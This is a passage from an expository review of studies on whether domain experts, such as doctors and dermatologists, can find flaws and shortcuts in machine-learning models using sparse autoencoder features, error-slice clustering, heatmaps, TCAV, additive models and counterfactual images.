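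Renzulli and colleagues set a harder test for features from a chest X-ray model. MedGemma had to use each feature's label to tell images that activated the feature from images that did not, where guessing would be right half the time. The autoencoder had 8,192 features, about 30% of which never activated. Only 21 distinct labels reached 70% accuracy, and the best, for a feature linked to severe fluid in the lungs, reached 82%. These results could reflect poor features, poor labels or MedGemma's mistakes in reading X-rays. Radiologists could help distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers write that medical experts still need to check the labels.

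AI models have even done a task that seems well suited to radiologists. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, trained on data in which every patient with the condition also had a chest drain, so the classifier could use the drain as a shortcut. Given X-rays that highlighted where each feature was most active, AI agents classified the feature as marking either a sign of the disease or something irrelevant, such as a tube or a wire.

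### What a good label can leave out

A feature can stay inactive on inputs that its label seems to cover. In the earlier example, the text about heart defects in infants did not activate the "heart disease" feature, because a more specific feature activated instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. A doctor who saw that "heart disease" was inactive might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the patient's heart condition.

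*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often such gaps occur in a small language model. The researchers had an AI model write ten new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored very well on the usual automatic test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation did not explain the failures, since human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples.

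Most of the well-labelled features were fairly reliable, since 82 is only about 6% of them. But Tian and colleagues had excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, and the share could be higher among these. The gaps also became more common, on average, as autoencoders grew larger.

### From a label to a model's mistakes

Even a perfect label does not show whether a feature affects the model's answer, so the five clinicians could understand a feature's label without knowing whether the feature caused any errors. Testing that requires changing the feature and seeing what happens. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) set individual features to zero in models that write reports on medical images, and measured how the number of errors per report changed. The features were not labeled with clinical concepts, but this method could still identify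 those that made reports worse.

Bouchacourt and Brison linked feature labels to a mistake in their retrieval system. Given a question about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a class of drugs, the system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. Features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the wrong passage, and only "infant health" favoured the right one. Because the ranking depends directly on the features, the researchers could calculate that these four accounted for 53% of the wrong passage's score and 35% of the right one's.

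A clinician could probably follow that explanation and suggest giving more weight to a patient's age. But the researchers worked out the explanation themselves, and they already knew which passage was correct. The five clinicians only predicted activations and did not look for mistakes.

No published study appears to have tested whether domain experts catch more of a model's errors when they can see sparse autoencoder features, but the tools for such a test are becoming available. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents software that lists a text classifier's features and shows how often the classifier is wrong when each one is active. A lawyer could use this list to look for topics that the model handles badly, without reading any activations. So far, the software's developers have tried it with five doctoral students who research how to interpret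 AI models and were already familiar with sparse autoencoders.

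## Do groups of similar errors lead people to a model's real weaknesses?

Slice discovery software groups a model's errors by similarity of input, and a person then describes what the inputs in each group have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues note in *Domino* (2022) that models that rely on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs often make mistakes on patients without a drain, and that missing a collapsed lung can be fatal. A doctor who saw a group of these patients' X-rays might recognise that the drains were missing, whereas an engineer might not.

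### How the software forms the groups

The software first turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs have similar numbers. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, gets its embeddings from a separate model. For everyday photographs, that model is CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

The software then sorts the embeddings into clusters. Ordinary clustering would group photographs only by what they show, so it could mix the model's errors with its successes. Domino also takes account of each image's correct label and the model's prediction. It looks for the clusters that maximise:

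$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. $P(S_j)$ is the share of images in cluster $j$, and the other probabilities measure how typical the image's embedding, label and prediction are of that cluster. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the errors affect the clustering. Domino ignores the errors if $\gamma$ is zero, and if it is very large, Domino puts all the false alarms together and all the missed cases together, whatever the images show.

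*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses activations from the audited model's last hidden layer. PlaneSpot compresses each image's activations to two numbers, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the results. It then ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, and a cluster of 10 images with 8 errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The user would see the larger cluster first, although the model has a higher error rate on the smaller one.

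### When a model's activations help

Domino needs only a model's answers, so it is an output audit with automatic sorting, whereas PlaneSpot needs access to the internals. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Domino's embeddings with the audited model's own activations, using models with known weaknesses. They used Domino's clustering for both and measured the share of a cluster's top ten images that belonged to the known weak group. For everyday photographs, that share was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP embeddings than with the model's own activations.

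The difference was much smaller when the weakness was a shortcut, and the model's activations were competitive with the alternatives on chest X-rays with shortcuts. A model that relies on chest drains probably represents them in its activations, but it may barely represent a rare kind of patient it never learned to recognise. Looking inside the model therefore seems more useful for finding shortcuts than rare cases.

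*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses a model's internals to group its errors by cause. The method estimates how much leaving out each training image would have changed the model's error on each test image. It then groups test images whose errors depend on the training data in similar ways, so that the model is "wrong for the same reason" on every image in a group. These groups could help an engineer repair the model, but a doctor might see nothing in common among the images if, for example, the errors came from a faint pattern left by one hospital's scanner.

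### Fifteen students and 180 descriptions

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who look at groups of similar errors describe a model's weaknesses correctly. The study used a model that detected objects in photographs, and covered aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four groups, and the researchers made four more by choosing errors at random.

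Each of the 15 participants saw 12 groups, with up to 20 images in each and a red border around every error. For each group, they described one kind of image they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three people saw each group, and none of them knew which method had produced it.

To check a description, Johnson and colleagues calculated a performance gap. If $D$ is all the images of an object and $\Phi$ is those that match the description, then:

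$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy on }D-\text{accuracy on }\Phi$$

Suppose the model detects 70% of all trains but only 33% of trains in photographs that match the description. The gap is 37 percentage points. The researchers counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 points, so this description would pass.

They used CLIP to search for matching photographs, checked the results by hand and kept up to 40 for each description. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the rest.

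| How the group was made | Correct descriptions | Images that matched the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically clear, but PlaneSpot's could be due to chance. Participants also found both methods' groups easier to describe than random errors. PlaneSpot had often matched or outperformed other methods in Plumb and colleagues' automatic tests, so those tests may be a poor guide to which software helps people most.

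The individual verdicts are rough. If a model is right on nine of 15 matching photographs, its true accuracy on that kind of photograph could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. CLIP also tends to choose photographs with an especially clear view of the object. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in the photographs that CLIP rated most typical, compared with 58% overall. To account for this, the researchers measured each gap against other photographs chosen by CLIP. They reached the same conclusions with two other versions of the check, but all three used CLIP. Domino also uses CLIP to form its groups, so the check may have favoured Domino.

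All the participants were computer-science students with some training in machine learning, so the study did not directly measure how domain experts perform. Johnson and colleagues suggest that clinicians might be better at describing what medical images have in common. Clinicians might also be too easily convinced by a familiar medical explanation, and only a test with clinicians could show which effect is larger.

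### Why a convincing group can mislead

In Johnson and colleagues' study, the number of images in a group that matched a description had almost no relationship with whether the description was correct (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), although people might reasonably trust a description more if it fits nearly every image. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

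An example from Plumb and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose a model recognises zebras in 90% of 200 photographs that also contain people, so it gets 20 wrong. Software that looks for errors could put those 20 in one group. Anyone who saw the group would notice that "zebras with people" describes every image, and the model would appear to fail on all such photographs. But if it also recognises 90% of zebras overall, the performance gap between these photographs and the full set is zero.

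Participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. The results of a one-person audit could therefore depend heavily on who did it. Disagreement could also be useful, because three different descriptions would give a team three possible weaknesses to test.

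### Shortcuts described by untrained people

In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a tool for people with no expertise in machine learning. It shows images from one category, with those the model classified correctly on the left and those it misclassified on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". CLIP then divides the images by whether they match the description, and a score from 0 to 1 shows how well the description separates errors from successes. If the score is low, the user can try again.

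In one test, 26 people looked for weaknesses in two models. One model distinguished water birds from land birds partly by the background, and the other identified blond hair partly by the person's gender. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each. Many found these shortcuts, writing descriptions such as "forest", "water" and "men", although others wrote things like "eyes" or "shoulders". Some also noticed that the second model often failed on bleached or darker blond hair, a weakness the researchers had not known about.

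Lee and colleagues then used the descriptions to retrain the models. On the kind of bird picture the model did worst on, accuracy averaged 69.8%, compared with 48.6% to 63.4% for models trained without descriptions. On the hair model's worst kind of picture, accuracy averaged 83.7%, compared with 31.1% to 65.8%. But the bird model's overall accuracy fell from about 95% to 84.1%.

This is good evidence that untrained people can describe some shortcuts, but the figures probably overstate how well they would do in an audit. The researchers used each participant's best description, which they chose by measuring accuracy on groups they already knew about. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw couldn't choose the best description that way. The shortcuts were also easy for anyone to see. Lee and colleagues themselves used the tool to find 31 less obvious weaknesses in a model trained on ImageNet,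 a large collection of photographs. For example, the model failed to recognise sliding doors on cars.

People can also start with a concern of their own instead of a group of errors. Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) had 13 Reddit users test a content moderation model on sets of comments, using a tool called Kaleidoscope. A user could check, for instance, whether the model flagged xenophobic comments more often than civil discussion. The tool helped users form and test a series of ideas about the model, but the study evaluated usability, so it provides little evidence of how often their conclusions were right.

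### Doctors comparing similar heartbeats

Doctors often reason from past cases, so they may find it natural to judge a model by the cases it treats as similar. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a test of this idea with 11 physicians and three medical students. The model classified single heartbeats from heart recordings as normal or as one of three abnormal types.

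For each new heartbeat, software retrieved the 50 training heartbeats with the most similar set of 32 activations in the model's last hidden layer. Participants saw how many of the 50 belonged to each type and could overlay their traces. They also used a second display, which showed the model's answer, its probability and LIME highlights. A third display showed the similar heartbeats with an editor, which let participants stretch or amplify a heartbeat and see how the model's answer changed.

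| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar heartbeats and editor | 67% | 50% |

When shown LIME explanations, participants agreed with the model's wrong answers more often than with its right ones, and half of them talked themselves out of a correct first impression. When shown similar heartbeats, they were much more sceptical of wrong answers. They often asked for more information about the patient instead of rejecting the answer, which would be a sensible response in a hospital.

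This is one of the most encouraging results for domain experts, because the similar heartbeats came from the model's activations but participants only needed to know how to read a heartbeat. However, each participant saw only four wrong answers per display, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. No display showed the model's answer alone, so some of the difference may be because LIME made participants perform worse.

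Participants were less successful at explaining the model's general weakness. The model classified 99.6% of normal heartbeats correctly but only about 70% of two rare types, and for the rare types it often retrieved heartbeats that didn't look alike. After small edits changed the model's answer, one participant began to doubt that it could tell one of these types from normal heartbeats. But participants did not consider that the training data might contain too few examples of the rare types. They understood this easily when the researchers explained it afterwards, which suggests that a short introduction to training data could make doctors better auditors.

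The choice of examples also matters. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to judge whether a model had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Each answer came with three training images of the digit the model had chosen. Participants judged 65% of answers correctly when shown the images closest to the input, and 70% when shown images more typical of that digit. Their trust in the model did not clearly change. Typical examples may make it easier to see that an input doesn't belong with them. The study did not test how well people judge answers without examples.

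### Grouping heatmaps instead of errors

A shortcut may cause no errors until the model is used on a new kind of data, so software that groups errors can miss it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) group heatmaps instead. To make each heatmap, their method passes the model's score for a label backwards through its layers, dividing the whole score among the image's pixels. It then clusters the heatmaps so that a person can look at a few typical patterns instead of thousands of separate images.

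The researchers tested the method on a model that recognised horses in a widely used collection of photographs, and found four patterns. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a small tag showing the photograph's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers confirmed this shortcut by changing the images. Removing the tag greatly weakened the model's evidence for a horse, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

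Clustering also revealed a shortcut in a second model, which recognised aeroplanes partly from the plain blue borders that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. In both cases, machine-learning researchers interpreted the results. A domain expert could probably recognise a source tag as irrelevant, but might not know that software adds borders to pictures.

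### Testing a description on new data

Recent medical studies show that the software can find groups that ordinary checks miss. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), a chest X-ray model was right less than 60% of the time on some groups but about 90% of the time on most. Sorting the X-rays by recorded details did not reveal the weak groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also reports success on medical images with both artificial and real flaws.

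User tests have mostly involved AI specialists. Six machine-learning experts who work on driver assistance tried the tool in *VISLIX* (2025), and four practitioners in *HiBug2* (2025) said which of two methods they preferred. In Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque's *ExCritique* (2026), 16 AI researchers and practitioners found more possible problems in AI-written explanations when they had interactive charts. No experiment seems to have measured how often doctors, lawyers or fraud analysts correctly describe a model's weaknesses from groups of errors.

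A description of a group of errors is a hypothesis until someone tests it on new data, no matter who wrote it. Suppose a radiologist suspects from a group of missed fractures that plaster casts confuse the model. The hospital would need to collect other X-rays of fractures under casts, including those the model gets right. If the model finds 90% of all fractures but only 60% of those under casts, the radiologist has found a real weakness. If it finds 88% of those under casts, casts make little difference, and the hospital could waste money collecting more of these X-rays for training.

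*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) applies the same principle to models that predict patients' risks. The researchers used one set of patients to find groups on which the models performed differently, then measured performance again on other patients. The two sets of estimates agreed closely. Most of the groups combined three or more characteristics, so a doctor who checked age, sex and blood pressure one at a time could have missed them.

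An interface could also help users question their own descriptions. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools retrieve images similar to those that support the user's idea, and propose that tools look for counterexamples instead. The radiologist would then see fractures that the model had detected under casts, and might notice that it missed only those under unusually thick casts. The researchers have not tested whether counterexamples lead to better descriptions, but several of their participants asked to see more images, and one wanted to check how good their own description was.

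Counterexamples can't help with a weakness that the software misses. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, Domino identified only 36% of the 1,235 known weak groups, though this was 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. They warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security, and recommend also testing models on representative data with accurate labels.

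## Can experts find a flaw that nobody told them to look for?

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a hospital's label by adding that label to other X-rays and seeing whether the answers change, but only if they already suspect the label. Grouping the model's errors won't reveal the shortcut either if it hasn't caused any yet. An explanation such as a heatmap that highlights the label might alert a radiologist who had no reason to suspect it.

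### Two hundred people and a planted shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations work this way. They altered the training images in one category by adding a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, so that a network could recognise the category from the alteration alone. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they made the same alteration to images that it had placed in other categories. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, $x^{+}$ is the altered image and $j$ is the category linked to the shortcut, the network's score is:

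$$P\big(f(x^{+})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

The researchers counted a network as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the linked category, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut. This check is an output audit, and it gives a clear answer only to someone who already knows what to add.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on a shortcut and did not warn the rest. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

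The gradients for a single image tend to be speckled, so SmoothGrad, which also produced the neurosurgeons' heatmaps, averages them over $N$ copies of the image with random noise $n_i$ added:

$$M(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x F(x+n_i)$$

Here $F$ is the score for the label. Adebayo and colleagues used 50 copies.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as floppy ears. The user collects images with and without floppy ears, and software trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights give a direction $v$ that represents the concept. For an image with activations $h$, the software calculates $\nabla F(h)\cdot v$, where $F$ is the model's score for a breed. For example, in a layer with two activations, a gradient of (3, −1) and a direction of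 (0.8, 0.6) give 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. This is positive, so a small step towards "floppy ears" would raise the breed's score. The TCAV score is the share of the breed's images for which the result is positive.

TCAV assumes that a single direction represents a concept well. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, cites doubts about this assumption as a reason for not using TCAV.

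The third explanation showed the training images that most influenced the model's error on a new image. If they all carried a tag, the user might suspect that the model was relying on the tag.

The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
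| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods helped unwarned participants reject it conclusively. The explanations had some effect, since unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model one point lower than the clean one. But a rating of 3 means they were unsure and doesn't show that they had identified the shortcut.

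The warning did not help participants who saw only the models' predictions and no explanations. They rated the clean model lower than the flawed one, so the warning seems to have made them suspicious of the wrong model.

The participants were not dog specialists, but most people know enough about dogs to see that a text tag has nothing to do with breed. The published ratings combine people with and without machine-learning experience, so they can't show whether that experience helped.

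### Why a suspected shortcut is easier to find

Adebayo and colleagues also used software to compare heatmaps, including those for a network that estimated children's bone development from X-rays of the hand. They had added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They scored how similar two maps looked on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

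When an X-ray carried the tag, the flawed network's SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of 0.66 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. With the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.20. A tag sits in one spot and looks out of place, but a blur is spread across the image, and a heatmap cannot show whether the model relies on the blur or on the things in the background.

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On these, the similarity between the flawed network's maps and a clean network's maps was 0.39, so the maps differed quite a lot. But an auditor usually has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and the flawed network's maps alone wouldn't reveal a tag that wasn't in the picture.

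Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged X-rays to a clean network, which did not rely on the tag, its SmoothGrad maps still had a similarity of 0.53 to a map that highlighted only the tag. Guided Backpropagation, a related method, was the best at highlighting a tag that the network did use (0.81), but its maps for a clean network were also more similar to the tag-only map (0.61) than SmoothGrad's were. A radiologist who saw the tag highlighted would still need to remove it from the X-ray and check whether the network's answer changed.

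TCAV was less prone to false alarms, but it could only test concepts that somebody had chosen. When the researchers tested for the tag, stripes and blur, it detected all but the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for flawed and clean networks were too similar to tell apart.

The researchers also examined a method that divides images into segments and treats the segments as concepts, so that nobody has to think of the concepts in advance. The software separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases, and segmentation did not work for the stripes or the blur.

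### Signals that software can read and people cannot

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain plenty of information about unknown shortcuts, and that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, a measure of how alike the heatmaps from flawed and clean models are barely distinguished ideal heatmaps, which scored 0.991, from pure noise, which scored 0.996.

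Instead, they trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the model behind it was flawed. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed models and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

On a collection of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified the flawed models from their heatmaps 99% to 100% of the time. It could do so even for images that lacked the shortcut and came from categories unrelated to it. On a collection of flat shapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was 72% to 83%. Concept-based explanations were less informative, and the classifier's accuracy with them was 57% to 74% across the two collections.

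This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's explanations. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of models with the same shortcut, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not have. No people took part, and Cardozo and colleagues write that human observers often couldn't see the signals. The two papers are therefore compatible, because heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut without people noticing it.

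Software like this might flag a suspicious model and leave a doctor to work out what was wrong. But it would first need many models with similar known flaws, and shapes on a plain background are much simpler than X-rays.

### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

The best-known case of doctors recognising an unexpected flaw comes from a model that needed no separate explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that predict whether a patient with pneumonia will die. Such a model could be used to decide who needs a hospital bed and who can recover at home. The models had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

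Doctors could explain the pattern. Hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received such good treatment that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had correctly learned what happened to patients who got this treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat, it might have sent some patients with asthma home.

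The researchers used an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. If $p$ is the predicted probability of death, the model is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The number $\beta_0$ is a starting value. Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers a limited number of feature pairs that matter in combination, and a doctor can view each pair as a coloured grid. If asthma contributes −0.4, it multiplies the odds of death by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67, so a 10% risk would become about 6.9% with asthma and everything else unchanged.

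The model consists entirely of these curves, so they cannot be unfaithful to it, as a summary might be. They also cover every feature, so a doctor could come across the asthma problem while looking through the graphs, whereas TCAV would have revealed it only if somebody had decided to test asthma.

The case is limited as evidence about unknown flaws because the researchers knew about the asthma pattern long before 2015. It first came to light in the 1990s, when a program produced it as an if-then rule from the same data. The additive model also showed that a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for a similar reason. But the case study didn't measure how many doctors would notice such patterns or how many flaws they would miss.

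*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a later tool that lets users select part of a curve, flatten or move it, and see how the change affects the model's accuracy. Physicians helped develop it and have used it to investigate models of pneumonia and sepsis. The formal evaluation involved seven data scientists, so it provides little evidence about how well doctors would edit a model without help.

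Editing the model requires care. A doctor could set asthma's contribution to zero so that it no longer lowers the predicted risk. But the model still couldn't estimate how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who don't get intensive care, because the data contain few such patients. Deleting asthma from the data before training could be worse, since the model might reproduce the same effect through related features, where it would be harder to see.

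### How software makes a counterfactual image

An additive model works well when the features have names, but a curve for each pixel of a photograph would mean nothing to a doctor. With photographs, a doctor can instead compare a real image with a counterfactual image, which is a copy altered so that the model gives a different answer, and describe what changed.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from 2023, made such images to audit models that classify skin lesions. They trained a generator, a network that receives a photograph and a target score and produces an altered photograph. Its training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

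$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}}$$

The first error is large when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. The second is large when the skin classifier doesn't give the altered picture the target score. The third is large when the generator can't turn the altered picture back into the original, and including it discourages unnecessary changes. An earlier version of the method gave this error a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues reduced the weight until people could see the differences between the original and altered pictures.

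The generator can mislead an auditor by making changes that don't affect the classifier's score. In the earlier version, the discriminator compared each generated picture only with real photographs that had received a similar score. If photographs that scored high for melanoma often included a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers to make its high-scoring pictures look typical, even if rulers had no effect on the score. A dermatologist would see a ruler appear and report a shortcut that didn't exist. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare generated pictures with all real photographs, which removes this reason to add a ruler.

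Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, explain a related problem. Ordinary image-translation software can turn a healthy X-ray into one that shows pneumonia without using the classifier. The result shows how the two groups of X-rays differ, but the classifier may use only some of those differences. Mertes and colleagues therefore included the classifier's decision when training their image generator. In a user study, medical non-experts formed better mental models of the classifier, and trusted it more, with these images than with either of two kinds of heatmap.

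### Two dermatologists and five skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps and a reproduction of a well-known academic model. For each photograph, the generators produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, compared the versions without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had labeled malignant.

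For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a list of options for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. The main analysis used 192 photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 pairs would take each dermatologist around 24 hours.

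The dermatologists found that all five classifiers relied on the darkness of the lesion, which they noted in most pairs. Dermatologists also use this sign. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, both of which can indicate melanoma.

Other differences were harder to justify medically. Depending on the classifier, the classification could change with the hair, brown spots or fine grooves on the skin around the lesion. Several classifiers also responded to how pink the whole picture was, which can depend on the lighting or the camera. In one case, an app called Scanoma misclassified a benign lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

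Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it consistently shifted the classifiers' predictions toward malignant. The effect was strongest in a classifier trained only on light skin. Earlier research had found that such classifiers perform worse on dark skin, and the audit suggests a possible reason. Nobody had told the dermatologists to look for one, though they may already have had the issue in mind. The generated pictures also can't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting, because the generator may change both together.

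The researchers tested one of the findings directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs and running the classifiers again. Making a picture pinker lowered one classifier's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. This is strong evidence for the colour finding. The researchers could not test most of the other findings this way, because no reliable method can change a pigment network, for example, without changing anything else.

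The audit shows that dermatologists can describe influences on a model without being given a list of possible ones, but not how many they would miss. The researchers hadn't planted any flaws, so they had no complete list to compare with the answers. They also didn't ask lay people or engineers to describe the same pairs. A lay person could probably notice that one picture was pinker, but might not notice an irregular pigment network or know that it is a legitimate sign of melanoma.

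Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor guide to which classifier was most accurate. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which picture in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate.

### Realistic pictures and unrealistic hearts

Newer software often makes counterfactual images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture in small steps. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful ...*, used one to alter photographs of the retina. Their software added some noise to a photograph and then removed the noise. At each step, a classifier's gradients pushed the picture towards "diseased" or "healthy", while a penalty kept it close to the original.

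The generated pictures looked real. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the one generated picture from each set of three. They were right 36.3% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%. In another test, five ophthalmologists judged whether pictures showed diabetic eye disease that needed referral. They were right for 81% of real pictures and 78% of generated ones.

Neither test shows that the changes match what the classifier uses. When the researchers guided the diffusion model with an ordinary classifier alone, it added barely noticeable signs of disease to healthy eyes but still removed such signs from diseased eyes. The removals may therefore have come partly from what the diffusion model had learned about normal retinas. To make the changes clearer, the researchers added guidance from a second, less accurate classifier, which they had trained to resist small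 misleading alterations. An ophthalmologist who saw a new haemorrhage in the final picture could therefore be seeing the effect of either classifier or of the diffusion model, and this problem would be harder to notice in a more realistic picture.

In *MiMICRI*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) present a tool that lets users replace part of one patient's heart scan with the same part from another patient's scan. They applied it to a model that predicts high blood pressure, producing 23,226 combined scans. Replacing only the muscle of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, never changed the prediction. This looked like a serious flaw because thickening of that muscle is one of the first things doctors check.

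A paediatric cardiologist who reviewed the tool offered another explanation. The muscle surrounds the chamber, so changing the shape of one changes the other, and the combined scans did not look like real hearts. Guo and colleagues consider this the more likely reason for the result. The model could also have been at fault, since it was only moderately good at distinguishing patients with high blood pressure from those without. The experiment can't settle the question, but the cardiologist recognised that a surprising explanation might be wrong. Software had not flagged the combined scans, because it could still identify the parts of the heart in them.

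Researchers can sometimes use further measurements to distinguish between two possible explanations. In Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues' *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026), pathologists watched images of tumour tissue change gradually and named the features that appeared or disappeared. The researchers also measured how much the predictions depended on the tissue's structure and how much on the dyes used to stain it. For a model that predicts a genetic feature of bowel cancer, structure accounted for most of the change in the predictions. A strong dependence on the dyes could have meant that the model was recognising which laboratory had stained the tissue instead of detecting signs of disease.

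### Who has to think of the flaw

In the dog-breed experiment, participants had to connect a heatmap or a score to a shortcut that might not be in the picture. With TCAV, someone also had to choose the right concept before the software could test it. The pneumonia model and the skin cancer audit didn't require such a guess. The pneumonia model displayed every feature, and the audit generated visible differences that the dermatologists could name. Whether experts have to guess the flaw may matter more than whether they can see the model's internals. The dermatologists never saw an activation or a gradient, although the researchers needed the classifiers' weights to make the pictures.

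The experts' contributions also led to something others could check. A hospital can look up whether patients with asthma went to intensive care, and a programmer can make a photograph pinker. But a radiologist who says only that a heatmap "looks wrong" gives an engineer little to test.

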